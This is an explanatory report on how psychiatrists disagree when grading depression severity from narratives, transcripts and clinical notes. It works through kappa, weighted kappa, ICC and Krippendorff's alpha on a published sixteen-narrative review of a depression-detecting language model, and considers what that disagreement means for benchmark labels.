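# How psychiatrists disagree when judging depression from text, and what that means for benchmark labels

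## What it means to grade depression from a text

Depression is a common mental disorder marked mainly by low mood and a loss of interest or pleasure in activities. About 280 million people had it in 2019, including 5% of adults, according to the World Health Organization's overview, *Depression*. Clinicians normally judge its severity by talking with the patient, but researchers also grade it from text. A psychiatrist or a computer program reads something a person said or wrote, or a clinician's writing about that person, and assigns a severity grade. In this report, the grade is one of four ordered categories: normal, mild, moderate or severe.

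Interest in grading depression from text has grown with large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text. Developers train and test these models on texts that are already labeled. The labels may come from a questionnaire, an interview or experts who read the text. Labels from these sources can differ, as can the judgments of two psychiatrists who read the same text.

### What a depressive episode is

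Psychiatrists work from two manuals, the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) and the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual (DSM-5-TR). Both build their account of depression on the depressive episode, a period of at least two weeks in which several symptoms occur together. Kingdon, Rowlands and Stein (2024), in *Clinical Features of Depressive Disorders*, set the two definitions side by side. Under DSM-5-TR a person must have at least five of these nine symptoms, most of the day and nearly every day, as a change from how they normally are:

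- depressed mood
- markedly less interest or pleasure in activities
- a significant change in weight or appetite
- insomnia or too much sleep
- agitation, or slowing of movement and speech, that other people can observe
- fatigue or loss of energy
- feelings of worthlessness or inappropriate guilt
- trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
- recurrent thoughts of death, suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt

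At least one of the five must be depressed mood or loss of interest, which psychiatrists call the core symptoms. ICD-11 has nearly the same list with hopelessness added, and also sets the threshold at five. ICD-11 requires that the symptoms significantly affect the person's ability to function, while DSM-5-TR requires significant distress or impaired functioning. DSM-5-TR also excludes symptoms caused by a drug or a medical condition.

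According to NIMH, the US government's mental health research institute, some people with depression have only a few symptoms and others have many. Under the criteria, two people can each have five of the nine symptoms and share only one. Someone who has lost interest in everything can qualify without reporting low mood, so a text with no sadness in it does not rule out depression.

Under both manuals, clinicians then grade the episode as mild, moderate or severe, based on the number and intensity of the symptoms and how much they impair the person's life. Raters of text also need a "normal" grade for people who are not in an episode.

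Much of this definition concerns duration, frequency, consequences and causes. People talking about their lives tend to describe what happened and how it felt, but they seldom mention how many days in the past two weeks they felt that way.

### The instruments

Four instruments recur in research on the severity of depression. The patient fills in one of them and a clinician completes the other three.

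| Instrument | Who gives the rating | Items and range | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Patient | 9 items, 0 to 27 | Past two weeks |
| Hamilton scale | Clinician | 17 items, 0 to 52 | Past one to two weeks |
| Montgomery-Åsberg scale | Clinician | 10 items, 0 to 60 | Chosen by the user |
| CGI-S | Clinician | 1 question, 1 to 7 | Usually the past seven days |

The PHQ-9, the depression part of the longer Patient Health Questionnaire, has one item for each of the nine DSM symptoms of depression (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, *The PHQ-9*, 2001). The shorter PHQ-8 omits the item on thoughts of death and self-harm. Respondents rate how often each problem has bothered them: not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). PHQ-9 totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Kroenke and colleagues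 chose these cutoffs partly because clinicians would find them easy to remember. They found that other cutoffs made no noticeable difference to how closely the score followed patients' functioning and use of health care.

The total leaves out some of what the manuals require. It measures how often symptoms occur but captures little about how severe they are. The score also excludes the answer to a further question about how difficult the problems have made work, home life and relationships. Kroenke and colleagues also expected a clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania before making any diagnosis. A dataset that stores only the total does not include the results of those checks.

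Their own validation study shows how much this matters. A mental health professional who had not seen the questionnaires interviewed 580 primary care patients by telephone and found major depression in 41. Of those 41, 88% had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, and 88% of the other patients had scored below 10. Those are good figures for a one-page form, but most of the patients were not depressed, so even a modest error rate produced many false alarms. Of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more, 36 had major depression, 34 had a lesser depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. Among the 120 patients in the "mild" band (5 to 9), 93 had no depressive disorder.

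The clinician-rated scales are older. Hamilton published the best known of them in *A rating scale for depression* (1960). A later review, *The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale*, traces it to the late 1950s, when the first antidepressants needed testing, and describes how quickly it became the standard measure in drug trials. According to *Standardizing the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* (2001), Hamilton meant it for inpatients already diagnosed with depression, and researchers by then used many versions and rarely made clear which one. A rating can take a clinician 15 to 30 minutes, and Kroenke and colleagues note that raters need substantial training before they agree reasonably well. The Montgomery-Åsberg scale is about half as long but also needs a trained clinician. Its designers picked items that change when treatment works.

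These scales weigh symptoms differently. Kingdon and colleagues point out that the Hamilton scale leans towards bodily complaints. The standard Hamilton and Montgomery-Åsberg scales also give points for reduced sleep and appetite but not for increases in either. A patient who sleeps twelve hours a day and overeats could score up to six points for those symptoms on the PHQ-9 but none on the matching Hamilton items. Scores on different scales may therefore correlate only moderately.

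The Clinical Global Impression of severity, or CGI-S, consists of a single question, "how mentally ill is the patient at this time?", which the clinician answers by comparing the patient with others they have known who had the same illness. The answers run from 1 (normal) through 4 (moderately ill) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). Busner and Targum (2007), in *The Clinical Global Impressions Scale*, tell raters to use all available information, including chart notes and reports from family, and acknowledge that no universally accepted guidelines exist for the seven points. Dunlop, Gray and Rapaport (2017), in *Transdiagnostic Clinical Global Impression Scoring for Routine Clinical Settings*, asked 24 clinical trial investigators what they relied on when choosing a score. Symptoms that emerged in the interview and scores on clinician-rated scales ranked highest, followed by the patient's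 functioning and visible behaviour. The investigators gave little weight to questionnaires that patients had filled in themselves, a category that includes the PHQ-9.

Experts disagree about the period a CGI-S rating should cover. Busner and Targum say it should reflect average severity over the past seven days. Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, interpreted the scale as measuring severity at the time of the visit and told their language model to prioritize the patient's current presentation.

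### What a rater has to read

In a live interview, a psychiatrist can observe the patient and ask questions. The observable signs that Kingdon and colleagues describe are a downturned mouth and furrowed brow, poor eye contact, slumped shoulders, and soft, slow speech with a delay before each answer. They warn that someone with milder depression may put on a good "social front", so that the low mood shows only in an unguarded moment. The psychiatrist can also use questions to find out when the symptoms began, whether they are getting worse, whether the patient has had earlier episodes or periods of mania, and whether a bereavement, an illness or a drug explains the symptoms better. A text preserves some of this information at best, and how much depends on the kind of text.

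A narrative is a person's own account of their life or feelings, written or transcribed from speech, and not a symptom checklist. In *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected narratives from 3,699 people in South Korea to train a language model, also called DepressLLM, to detect depression. Participants recalled a joyful memory and a painful one for at least three minutes each, and interviewers gave minimal prompts only when someone struggled to start or continue. The wider project gathered sound and video, but the model received only the transcripts. Texts like these are full of events and emotion, but nobody has asked the speaker about sleep or appetite. The events may also have happened long ago, since nearly 59% of the participants were 60 or older.

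Symptoms are more likely to come up by name in an interview transcript, because the interviewer asks about them. Moon and colleagues also tested their model on DAIC-WOZ, a public collection of 189 clinical interviews with PHQ-8 scores, and found that the interviews contained many explicit phrases about poor sleep and about whether the person was in therapy. The transcripts average 2,756 tokens (the word pieces that a language model processes), compared with 364 for the Korean narratives. But a plain transcript leaves out facial expressions and tone of voice, and a reader cannot follow up on an evasive answer.

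A rater who grades a clinician's note reads what another expert chose to record. The note may include slowed speech or a flat expression, which a transcript would miss, but it leaves out most of the patient's own words. Li and colleagues had three psychiatrists grade 77 notes written by psychiatrists at Johns Hopkins, with a median length of 1,007 words. In the median note, 81% of the text was copied from earlier notes, so a reader may struggle to tell which sentences describe the patient's current state.

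A vignette is a short case description written for training or research. Busner and Targum offer one about a 38-year-old lawyer with a month of early waking, guilt, poor appetite and tearfulness. She has no suicidal thoughts and still works her normal hours, though she has had to fight back tears in a meeting, and no one has noticed. They suggest a CGI-S score of 4. Her symptoms have begun to affect her work, which rules out a lower score, but they have not distinctly impaired it, which would call for a 5. The vignette covers duration, functioning and risk in a few lines and includes only details that bear on the score. Real patients are vaguer and contradict themselves, so raters may agree more on vignettes than they would on real patients.

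Social media posts offer the least context. A reader often knows nothing about the writer's age, health or circumstances, or how they felt the next day. The labels can also be based on little evidence. Moon and colleagues criticise earlier datasets that marked users as depressed based on certain keywords or a self-reported diagnosis, and assumed that everyone else was healthy.

### From a text to a label

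A label is the answer attached to a text in an AI dataset. The reference standard is the measurement that the dataset's builders treat as the correct answer, such as a questionnaire score, a diagnostic interview or the verdict of a panel of readers. A benchmark is a set of labelled texts for comparing models. The model receives each text without its label and returns a grade or score, which a program checks against the label. Accuracy is the share of outputs that match the labels, all of which are assumed to be correct.

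For the Korean narratives, the reference standard is the participant's PHQ-9 score. Moon and colleagues use it to classify participants as normal or depressed, and report results for cutoffs of 5 and 10. The lower cutoff classifies 1,403 of the 3,699 participants as depressed, and the higher one classifies 562. The category of 841 participants, more than a fifth of the total, therefore depends on the cutoff, even though their narratives are the same.

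The choice of reference standard matters as much as the cutoff. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a study of patients at US sleep centers, cites a pooled analysis of about 44,500 people that compared PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more with diagnostic interviews. With the same items and cutoff, the questionnaire identified 88% of people in a current depressive episode when the interviews were semi-structured, which leaves the interviewer room to probe, but between 67% and 75% when the interviews were fully scripted.

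An invented example shows how this can play out for a single text. A woman of 63 takes part in a study like the Korean one and gives this account:

> The happiest I remember is the day my daughter opened her shop. The whole street came. The worst was the winter after my husband died. I hardly ate. I stayed indoors for weeks and could see no reason to get up. Now I mind my grandson in the mornings. My back aches and I sleep badly, but who doesn't at my age?

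On the PHQ-9, she marks poor sleep and tiredness as present nearly every day, poor appetite on several days, and everything else as absent. Her total is 7, which is in the mild range. A benchmark with a cutoff of 5 would label her depressed, while one with a cutoff of 10 would label her normal.

An interviewer asks about her back and learns that she strained it last month lifting the boy and that the pain wakes her at night. Her husband died eleven years ago. She looks forward to the mornings and laughs when she describes them, and the interviewer grades her normal.

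A psychiatrist who has only the transcript cannot know any of that. They read about a bereavement with no date, weeks of not eating or going out, current poor sleep, and a closing remark that could be good humor or resignation. Moderate seems a reasonable grade, and the interviewer might have given it too if the facts behind the same words had been different.

Suppose that a model reads the transcript and answers "mild". That answer is right if the label came from the questionnaire, but wrong if it came from the interviewer or the reader. In a real example, two psychiatrists reviewed sixteen Korean narratives on which DepressLLM had confidently contradicted the PHQ-9, and they did not always agree with each other. When experts disagree about the label, it is unclear what a model's accuracy score measures.

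## Measuring agreement: two psychiatrists and sixteen narratives

Moon and colleagues published both psychiatrists' grades for all sixteen narratives in their review of DepressLLM's confident errors. The review is small enough to check by hand, which makes it convenient for learning the agreement statistics that larger studies use.

### How the review worked

The researchers collected the 3,699 narratives from psychiatric patients and healthy volunteers at two hospitals of Chonnam National University between August 2021 and January 2025. They then fine-tuned four language models, one from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and three that anyone can download, to predict a participant's PHQ-9 total from the transcript alone.

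A language model produces a probability for each possible next piece of text, which in this case means a probability for each score from 0 to 27. Moon and colleagues turn these into a yes-or-no answer by adding up the probabilities on one side of the cutoff:

P(depression) = sum of the probabilities of all scores at or above the cutoff

Confidence = 2 × |P(depression) − 0.5|

Confidence is 0 when the model gives even odds and 1 when it puts all the probability on one side of the cutoff. For the first narrative in the review, the model answered "normal" with a confidence of 0.956, which means it put the chance of depression at about 2%. Confidence depends only on how the probability is split at the cutoff, so a model can have a confidence of 1 that someone scored at least 5 and still spread its probability widely between 8 and 20.

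On the Korean narratives, the model reached an AUC of 0.789. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed participant receives a higher P(depression) than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.95, the AUC rose to 0.904. The sixteen narratives come from the confident predictions that were still on the wrong side of the cutoff, a PHQ-9 score of 5 in this analysis. Twelve of the participants scored between 0 and 4, but the model predicted scores from 8 to 24. The other four scored between 5 and 11, and the model predicted 0 for all of them.

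Each psychiatrist graded every narrative as normal, mild, moderate or severe, and commented on the model's reasoning. Some comments discuss the model's confidence and the participant's PHQ-9 score, so the psychiatrists had this information at some point in the review. If they saw it before grading, it may have led them to agree more than they would have from the transcript alone.

All of this comes from an August 2025 preprint. Moon distributes one version of the model on an undated page, where he mentions a paper in preparation whose title begins "A Domain-Adapted Large Language Model". A journal version may therefore appear under that title, possibly with different figures.

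These are the sixteen pairs of grades, with the PHQ-9 score and the model's prediction for each.

| Narrative | PHQ-9 score | Model's prediction | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | Normal | Normal | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | Normal | Normal | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | Moderate | Severe | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | Mild | Moderate | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 13 | Mild | Mild | 0 |
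| 6 | 4 | 8 | Mild | Mild | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 10 | Mild | Moderate | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | Moderate | Severe | 1 |
| 9 | 4 | 19 | Mild | Moderate | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | Mild | Moderate | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 15 | Moderate | Severe | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 24 | Moderate | Moderate | 0 |
| 13 | 11 | 0 | Normal | Mild | 1 |
| 14 | 5 | 0 | Normal | Mild | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 10 | Normal | Severe | 3 |
| 16 | 0 | 15 | Normal | Mild | 1 |

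Agreement statistics depend only on how often each combination of grades occurred, not on which narratives received it, so the usual first step is to count the combinations. In the table below, the rows are psychiatrist A's grades and the columns are psychiatrist B's. The narratives that both psychiatrists graded the same lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

| | B: normal | B: mild | B: moderate | B: severe | Total for A |
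|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: normal | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| A: mild | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| A: moderate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A: severe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for B | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 16 |

### Percent agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which the two raters gave the same answer:

Percent agreement = cases with the same answer ÷ all cases

Moon and colleagues treated mild, moderate and severe as one answer, "depressed". On that basis, the psychiatrists agreed on twelve of the sixteen narratives (two normal, ten depressed), or 75%, and disagreed on four. This 12-to-4 split is the paper's only measure of agreement. This section's other agreement figures for the sixteen narratives are new calculations from the published grades.

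The psychiatrists chose the same one of the four grades for only five of the sixteen narratives, or 31%. In the other seven of the twelve "agreements", their grades differed, as with narrative 3, which A graded moderate and B graded severe. Whether those seven should count as agreement depends on what the labels are for. Someone deciding whom to invite for an interview can ignore the difference between mild and moderate, but a developer who wants a model to report severity needs labels that distinguish them.

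Moon and colleagues conclude from the four splits that there is no "absolute ground truth, even among trained experts". The psychiatrists chose different grades for eleven of the sixteen narratives, which supports that conclusion more strongly than the four splits alone.

Percent agreement can also be calculated separately for each diagnosis. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of psychiatric notes, takes the cases where at least one of two psychiatrists chose a given diagnosis and reports the share where both did. That share was 92.4% for recurrent depressive disorder with a current moderate episode, 69.3% for paranoid schizophrenia, and 62.8% for unspecified dementia.

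The same calculation on the Korean narratives gives 71% for "depressed" (ten of fourteen) but only 33% for "normal" (two of six). For "moderate" it gives 13%, because eight narratives received that grade from at least one psychiatrist and only one received it from both. That is far below the 92.4% in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, but the two tasks were very different. Its psychiatrists read clinical notes, and moderate recurrent depression was the most frequent diagnosis in the set. When one answer is very common, two raters will often both choose it even if neither reads closely.

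### Kappa

Kappa corrects for that problem. It compares the agreement that occurred with the agreement that would be expected if the two raters' answers had nothing to do with each other:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Chance agreement is the share of matching pairs when each of A's sixteen grades is paired with each of B's sixteen, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 pairs. The calculation accounts for how often each psychiatrist uses each grade but ignores which narrative each grade was for.

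For depressed versus normal, A has 6 normal cards and 10 depressed ones, and B has 2 and 14. The number of matching pairings is 6 × 2 + 10 × 14 = 152, and 152 ÷ 256 is 59%. So two psychiatrists with these habits would agree on about 59% of narratives without reading any of them. They actually agreed on 75%:

Kappa = (0.750 − 0.594) ÷ (1 − 0.594) = 0.38

In other words, the psychiatrists covered a little over a third of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

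For the four grades, 6 × 2 + 6 × 5 + 4 × 5 + 0 × 4 = 62 of the 256 possible pairings match, so chance agreement is 24%. The two psychiatrists agreed on 31% of the narratives, which gives a kappa of 0.09, barely better than chance.

The correction for chance matters most when one rater hardly varies. On the question of whether a narrative is severe, B said yes for four narratives and A for none, so they agreed on the other twelve, which is 75% again. But A gave the same answer every time, which carried no information about which narratives were severe. Chance agreement is also 75%, so kappa is 0. The same percentage agreement therefore gives a kappa of 0.38 for one question and 0 for another.

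Kappa also has an upper limit that depends on how often each psychiatrist uses each grade. A graded six narratives as normal and B graded only two, so they could agree on at most two normal and ten depressed narratives. They reached that maximum, and 0.38 is the highest kappa possible with those totals. A kappa of 1 would have required both psychiatrists to grade the same number of narratives as normal.

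### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats every difference as equally bad. Mild versus moderate counts the same as normal versus severe, although the first is a near miss and the second could mean the difference between sending someone home and sending them for urgent care. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty according to its size:

Weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty ÷ average chance penalty)

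With linear weights, the penalty is the number of steps between the two grades. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number, so a three-step difference carries nine times the penalty of a one-step difference.

The two psychiatrists' grades differ by one step on ten of the sixteen narratives and by three steps on narrative 15. The total is 13 steps, an average of 0.81 per narrative. Across the 256 shuffled pairings, the total is 304 steps, an average of 1.19. The linear-weighted kappa is 1 − 0.81 ÷ 1.19, or 0.32.

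For quadratic weights, the observed penalties total 10 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 19, an average of 1.19 per narrative. The shuffled pairings average 2.23 because they often match "normal" with "severe", and squaring gives those pairings large penalties. The quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.47.

On a widely used verbal scale, a kappa of up to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". The psychiatrists' agreement on the same sixteen pairs of grades is therefore slight (0.09), fair (0.32 or 0.38) or moderate (0.47), depending on the version of kappa.

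The kappa values differ so much because the psychiatrists seldom chose the same grade but were usually only one step apart. Unweighted kappa gives no credit for being close, so it is very low. Quadratic weighting penalizes one-step differences only slightly, so it gives a much higher value. Combining the three depressed grades removes some one-step differences (mild versus moderate, moderate versus severe) but still counts normal versus mild as a full disagreement. These versions are all valid but measure different kinds of agreement, so readers need to know the version and the categories to interpret a reported kappa.

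With quadratic weights, one case can dominate the result in a small sample. Narrative 15 accounts for 9 of the 19 penalty points. Without it, the quadratic-weighted kappa would be 0.66, or "substantial" on the verbal scale, while the unweighted kappa would stay at 0.09. Anyone quoting a weighted kappa from a small study should look at the largest disagreements one by one.

### Why kappa depends on the mix of cases

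Kappa also changes with the proportion of depressed people in the sample, even if the raters' skill stays the same. Here are two invented reviews of sixteen narratives. In both, the psychiatrists agree on twelve and disagree on four, with two disagreements in each direction.

| | Both say normal | Both say depressed | Splits | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sample | 6 | 6 | 4 | 75% | 0.50 |
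| Mostly depressed sample | 0 | 12 | 4 | 75% | −0.14 |

In the second review, each psychiatrist answered "depressed" for fourteen of the sixteen narratives. At that rate, they would agree on 78% of narratives by chance. They actually agreed on 75%, slightly less than chance, so kappa is negative (−0.14). This is partly fair, because they never agreed on who was normal, but a reader who saw only the kappa might think they disagreed about nearly everything.

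The effect also appears when the raters' skill stays constant. Two psychiatrists who each correctly classify 90% of people with depression and 90% of people without it, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on 82% of cases in any sample. If half the people in the sample are depressed, their kappa is 0.64. If 15% are depressed, about the share of the Korean participants who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, it falls to 0.48. If 5% are depressed, roughly the rate among adults worldwide, it is 0.25.

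A kappa from a psychiatric clinic and a kappa from a community survey are not directly comparable. A lower kappa in the survey could mean that the raters were less reliable, or that few of the people they rated were depressed. Publishing the full table of grades solves this problem, because readers can see how common each grade was and calculate whatever they like. Moon and colleagues published theirs, which is why anyone can calculate these statistics.

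Some statisticians consider kappa's dependence on the mix of cases a flaw. Others think kappa should be lower when nearly everyone in a sample is normal, because telling people apart is then harder. The second view has some merit for labelling a dataset, since labels that are nearly all "normal" can have very high percent agreement and still be useless for teaching a model what depression looks like.

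### The intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa suits two raters who sort cases into categories. Studies of depression often have a different design, such as several clinicians giving total scores on the Hamilton scale. In those studies researchers usually report an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the people rated:

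ICC = variation between cases ÷ (variation between cases + variation between raters + leftover variation)

"Variation between raters" means that one rater scores higher than another on average. Leftover variation is everything else, including cases the raters read differently.

An ICC requires numbers, and the natural scoring is 0 for normal, 1 for mild, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. With these scores, the three sources of variation in the sixteen narratives are 0.558, 0.313 and 0.281, and the ICC is 0.48. This is almost the same as the quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.47 because both measures use squared differences, and with larger samples they become practically identical.

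The ICC comes in several versions, which can give quite different values for the same grades. The one above measures absolute agreement, so it is lower if one rater is consistently stricter. A version for consistency ignores such differences and measures only whether the raters put the cases in the same order with similar gaps between them. It leaves the 0.313 out of the formula, which raises the ICC to 0.67 for these grades because B gave the higher grade in all eleven disagreements.

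Another version of the ICC measures the reliability of the mean of the two psychiatrists' grades. It is higher, at 0.65 for absolute agreement, because averaging cancels out some of their individual quirks. Papers may report this figure when their labels are averages, but not as the reliability of a single psychiatrist.

All versions of the ICC assume equal steps between grades, so that a change from normal to mild counts as much as one from moderate to severe. This assumption is reasonable for a Hamilton or PHQ-9 total but more doubtful for four broad grades. Like kappa, the ICC also depends on the sample. It is higher for a group that ranges from well to severely ill than for outpatients who are all moderately ill, because the first group has more variation between cases.

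Krippendorff's alpha is useful when the data are untidy. Large annotation projects may have ten raters who each read a different part of the dataset, so that one text has five labels and the next has two. Ordinary kappa cannot handle this, but alpha can. Its formula resembles that of weighted kappa:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Kappa and alpha differ mainly in how they calculate expected disagreement. Kappa uses a separate distribution of grades for each rater. Alpha pools all the grades and draws pairs from the pool, so it makes no allowance for each rater's grading habits. With alpha, the researcher also chooses how to measure the distance between two grades. If all differences count equally, alpha for the sixteen narratives is 0.08, close to the unweighted kappa. The ordinal version bases the distance on how many of the pooled grades lie between the two,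 and gives 0.43.

### The margin of error and the choice of cases

Sixteen narratives is a very small sample for any of these statistics. The table below gives a rough 95% interval for each of the main ones, which is the range of underlying values reasonably consistent with the two psychiatrists' judgments.

| Measure | Result | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, depressed or normal | 75% | 51% to 90% |
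| Agreement, four grades | 31% | 14% to 56% |
| Kappa, depressed or normal | 0.38 | −0.03 to 0.80 |
| Kappa, four grades | 0.09 | −0.18 to 0.36 |
| Linear-weighted kappa | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.54 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.47 | 0.13 to 0.81 |

The review's results are compatible with anything from almost no agreement beyond chance to very good agreement on who is depressed. The intervals for kappa rely on formulas meant for large samples, so these wide ranges are only approximate. Researchers would need about 70 narratives to estimate an agreement rate of about 75% to within ten percentage points either way, and nearly 300 to estimate it to within five.

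The intervals also include only the uncertainty from sampling narratives, not from the choice of A and B as the psychiatrists. A different pair might have agreed much more or much less on the same sixteen texts, and that variation can't be estimated from only two raters.

A larger problem is that Moon and colleagues selected the sixteen narratives because the model gave a confident answer that the PHQ-9 label contradicted, not to represent the other 3,683. That was a sensible way to investigate the model's errors, but it could have raised or lowered the psychiatrists' agreement.

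The choice of narratives might have made agreement easier. The model tends to be confident when the language points strongly one way, and several of these narratives describe suicide attempts, while others are cheerful almost throughout. A typical narrative probably contains weaker signals, so psychiatrists might find it harder to grade. But the choice might also have made agreement harder, because all sixteen narratives come from people whose questionnaires did not match their words. If such cases confuse human readers too, two psychiatrists would agree more often on ordinary narratives, where the story and the symptoms fit together.

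The mix of cases is also unusual. Psychiatrist A graded 63% of the sixteen narratives as depressed and B graded 88%, whereas 38% of all participants reached the PHQ-9 cutoff of 5. Kappa depends on this mix, so it would probably differ from 0.38 on the full dataset even if the psychiatrists graded every narrative the same way they graded these sixteen.

The review therefore cannot provide an agreement rate for Korean narratives or for psychiatrists in general. It does show that one psychiatrist can grade a short transcript as normal and another grade it as severe, as happened with narrative 15. To estimate how often such disagreements occur, researchers would need to draw narratives at random from each range of PHQ-9 scores and have several psychiatrists grade them without seeing the scores or the model's answers.

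## Same information, different reading: how much psychiatrists agree across tasks

The two psychiatrists in the Korean review read the same sixteen transcripts but graded eleven of them differently. In a clinic, two psychiatrists assessing one patient would normally interview the patient separately and might learn different facts. Researchers therefore distinguish information variance, which is disagreement that arises because raters learned different things about the patient, from interpretation variance, which is disagreement that remains when raters have the same information.

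Both kinds of variance could arise with the 63-year-old widow in the invented example. Suppose one interviewer asks when her husband died and learns that it was eleven years ago, while another doesn't ask and assumes it was last winter. If their grades differ for that reason, the cause is information variance. If both know the date and that back pain wakes her at night, but one counts the poor sleep towards depression and the other attributes it to her back, the difference is interpretation variance.

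Two people who read the same transcript have the same information, so there is no information variance between them. Interpretation variance remains and may grow, because readers can't ask the widow for the date. Each has to guess it or leave it open, and careful readers may handle this differently.

*Sources of unreliability in depression ratings* (2009) gives a rough idea of how much each source of disagreement contributes. Two raters separately interviewed each of 30 people with depression on the same day, scored them on the Hamilton scale and explained their scores. Independent assessors then used the explanations, transcripts and videotapes to pick the main reason for each discrepancy. For 30% of the discrepancies, the raters had asked different questions and obtained different information. For 39%, they attached different significance to what they had observed. Different rules for scoring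 an item explained 27%, and differences in what the raters noticed or remembered explained 4%.

The study uses the term "interpretation variance" only for the 39%, but the last three reasons, which together account for 70% of the discrepancies, could all make two people disagree about the same transcript. That share would probably be lower for ordinary clinical conversations. The Hamilton scale specifies which symptoms raters should cover, so their questions overlap more than those of two psychiatrists who interview in their own way.

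### Videotapes and separate interviews

In the 1960s, American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. To test whether the patients or the psychiatrists differed, Kendell, Cooper and colleagues showed the same videotaped interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, to large audiences of trained psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles (*Diagnostic Criteria of American and British Psychiatrists*, 1971).

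The two countries' psychiatrists still disagreed sharply about some of the patients. The American concept of schizophrenia was much broader and included parts of what British psychiatrists regarded as depressive illness, manic illness, neurotic illness and personality disorder. Information variance could not explain any of this disagreement.

The result also matters for choosing who labels a dataset, because psychiatrists who share a country's habits can agree well with one another and still disagree with equally qualified colleagues elsewhere. High agreement between two raters from the same hospital may partly reflect their shared training.

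Other researchers of that period also blamed the definitions. Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues (2006), in *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited*, describe a study by Ward and colleagues in which two psychiatrists interviewed each patient a few minutes apart, then met to work out why their diagnoses differed. They attributed 62.5% of the disagreements to inadequate diagnostic categories, 32.5% to the clinicians and 5% to changes in the patient. The American Psychiatric Association responded to such findings with DSM-III, the 1980 edition of its manual, which set out explicit criteria for each disorder. The overall kappa reported from its field trials was 0.72 for the main psychiatric disorders.

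That figure was partly a product of the method. For about a third of the patients in the DSM-III trials, both clinicians rated the same interview, which one of them had conducted. Many of the reliability tests for the next edition, DSM-IV, used videotapes. In the DSM-5 trials, two clinicians instead interviewed each patient on separate occasions, using their usual methods and without knowing about earlier diagnoses (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013, *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*). The trials involved 279 clinicians from various disciplines and 2,246 patients, of whom more than 86% had both interviews (Clarke and colleagues, 2013, *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I*).

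For major depression, the pooled kappa was 0.28, with a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.35. Site kappas ranged from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 at UCLA. At the Houston site, where kappa was 0.25, clinicians diagnosed major depression in about 36% of patients. Those two figures imply that when one clinician made the diagnosis, the other agreed only about 52% of the time.

Separate interviews cannot be the whole explanation, because post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had a kappa of 0.69 at the same Houston site with the same procedure. Depression seems harder to agree on. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, a commentary on the results, points out that the criteria for major depression cover a very wide range of people, from gravely disabled patients to many who never seek treatment. Depression also often accompanies other disorders, and the trials did not exclude such patients. Of the 43 Houston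 patients who were selected for PTSD and had both interviews, at least one clinician diagnosed major depression in 26.

*Method Matters* (Chmielewski, Clark and colleagues, 2015) compared how often clinicians agreed when they judged the same interview and when they conducted separate ones. Interviewers diagnosed 339 psychiatric patients using a structured interview based on DSM-IV. For 49 patients, a second clinician diagnosed them from an audio recording of that interview. For 218, a second clinician conducted a new interview. The average kappa across disorders was 0.80 with recordings and 0.47 with separate interviews. The patients' own reports of their symptoms stayed stable between interviews, so real changes in their condition probably do not explain the gap.

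The gap suggests that information variance matters a good deal, but the gap may exaggerate its effect. Someone who listens to a recording hears which answers the interviewer followed up on and which they didn't, and these choices hint at the interviewer's opinion. Part of the agreement on recordings may therefore come from the listener following that opinion.

Interviewers can also get more similar information when the questions are fixed in advance. A 2026 meta-analysis by Weiyi Xie and colleagues, *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, examined repeated interviews of this kind. HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* gives their pooled kappa for mental disorders as 0.65. NovoPsych's *Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews in Behavioural Health*, from a vendor of assessment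 software, puts the kappa for depressive disorders at about 0.63 to 0.64. The kappa for depressive disorders is more than twice the DSM-5 figure for major depression, although the patients and interviewers also differed.

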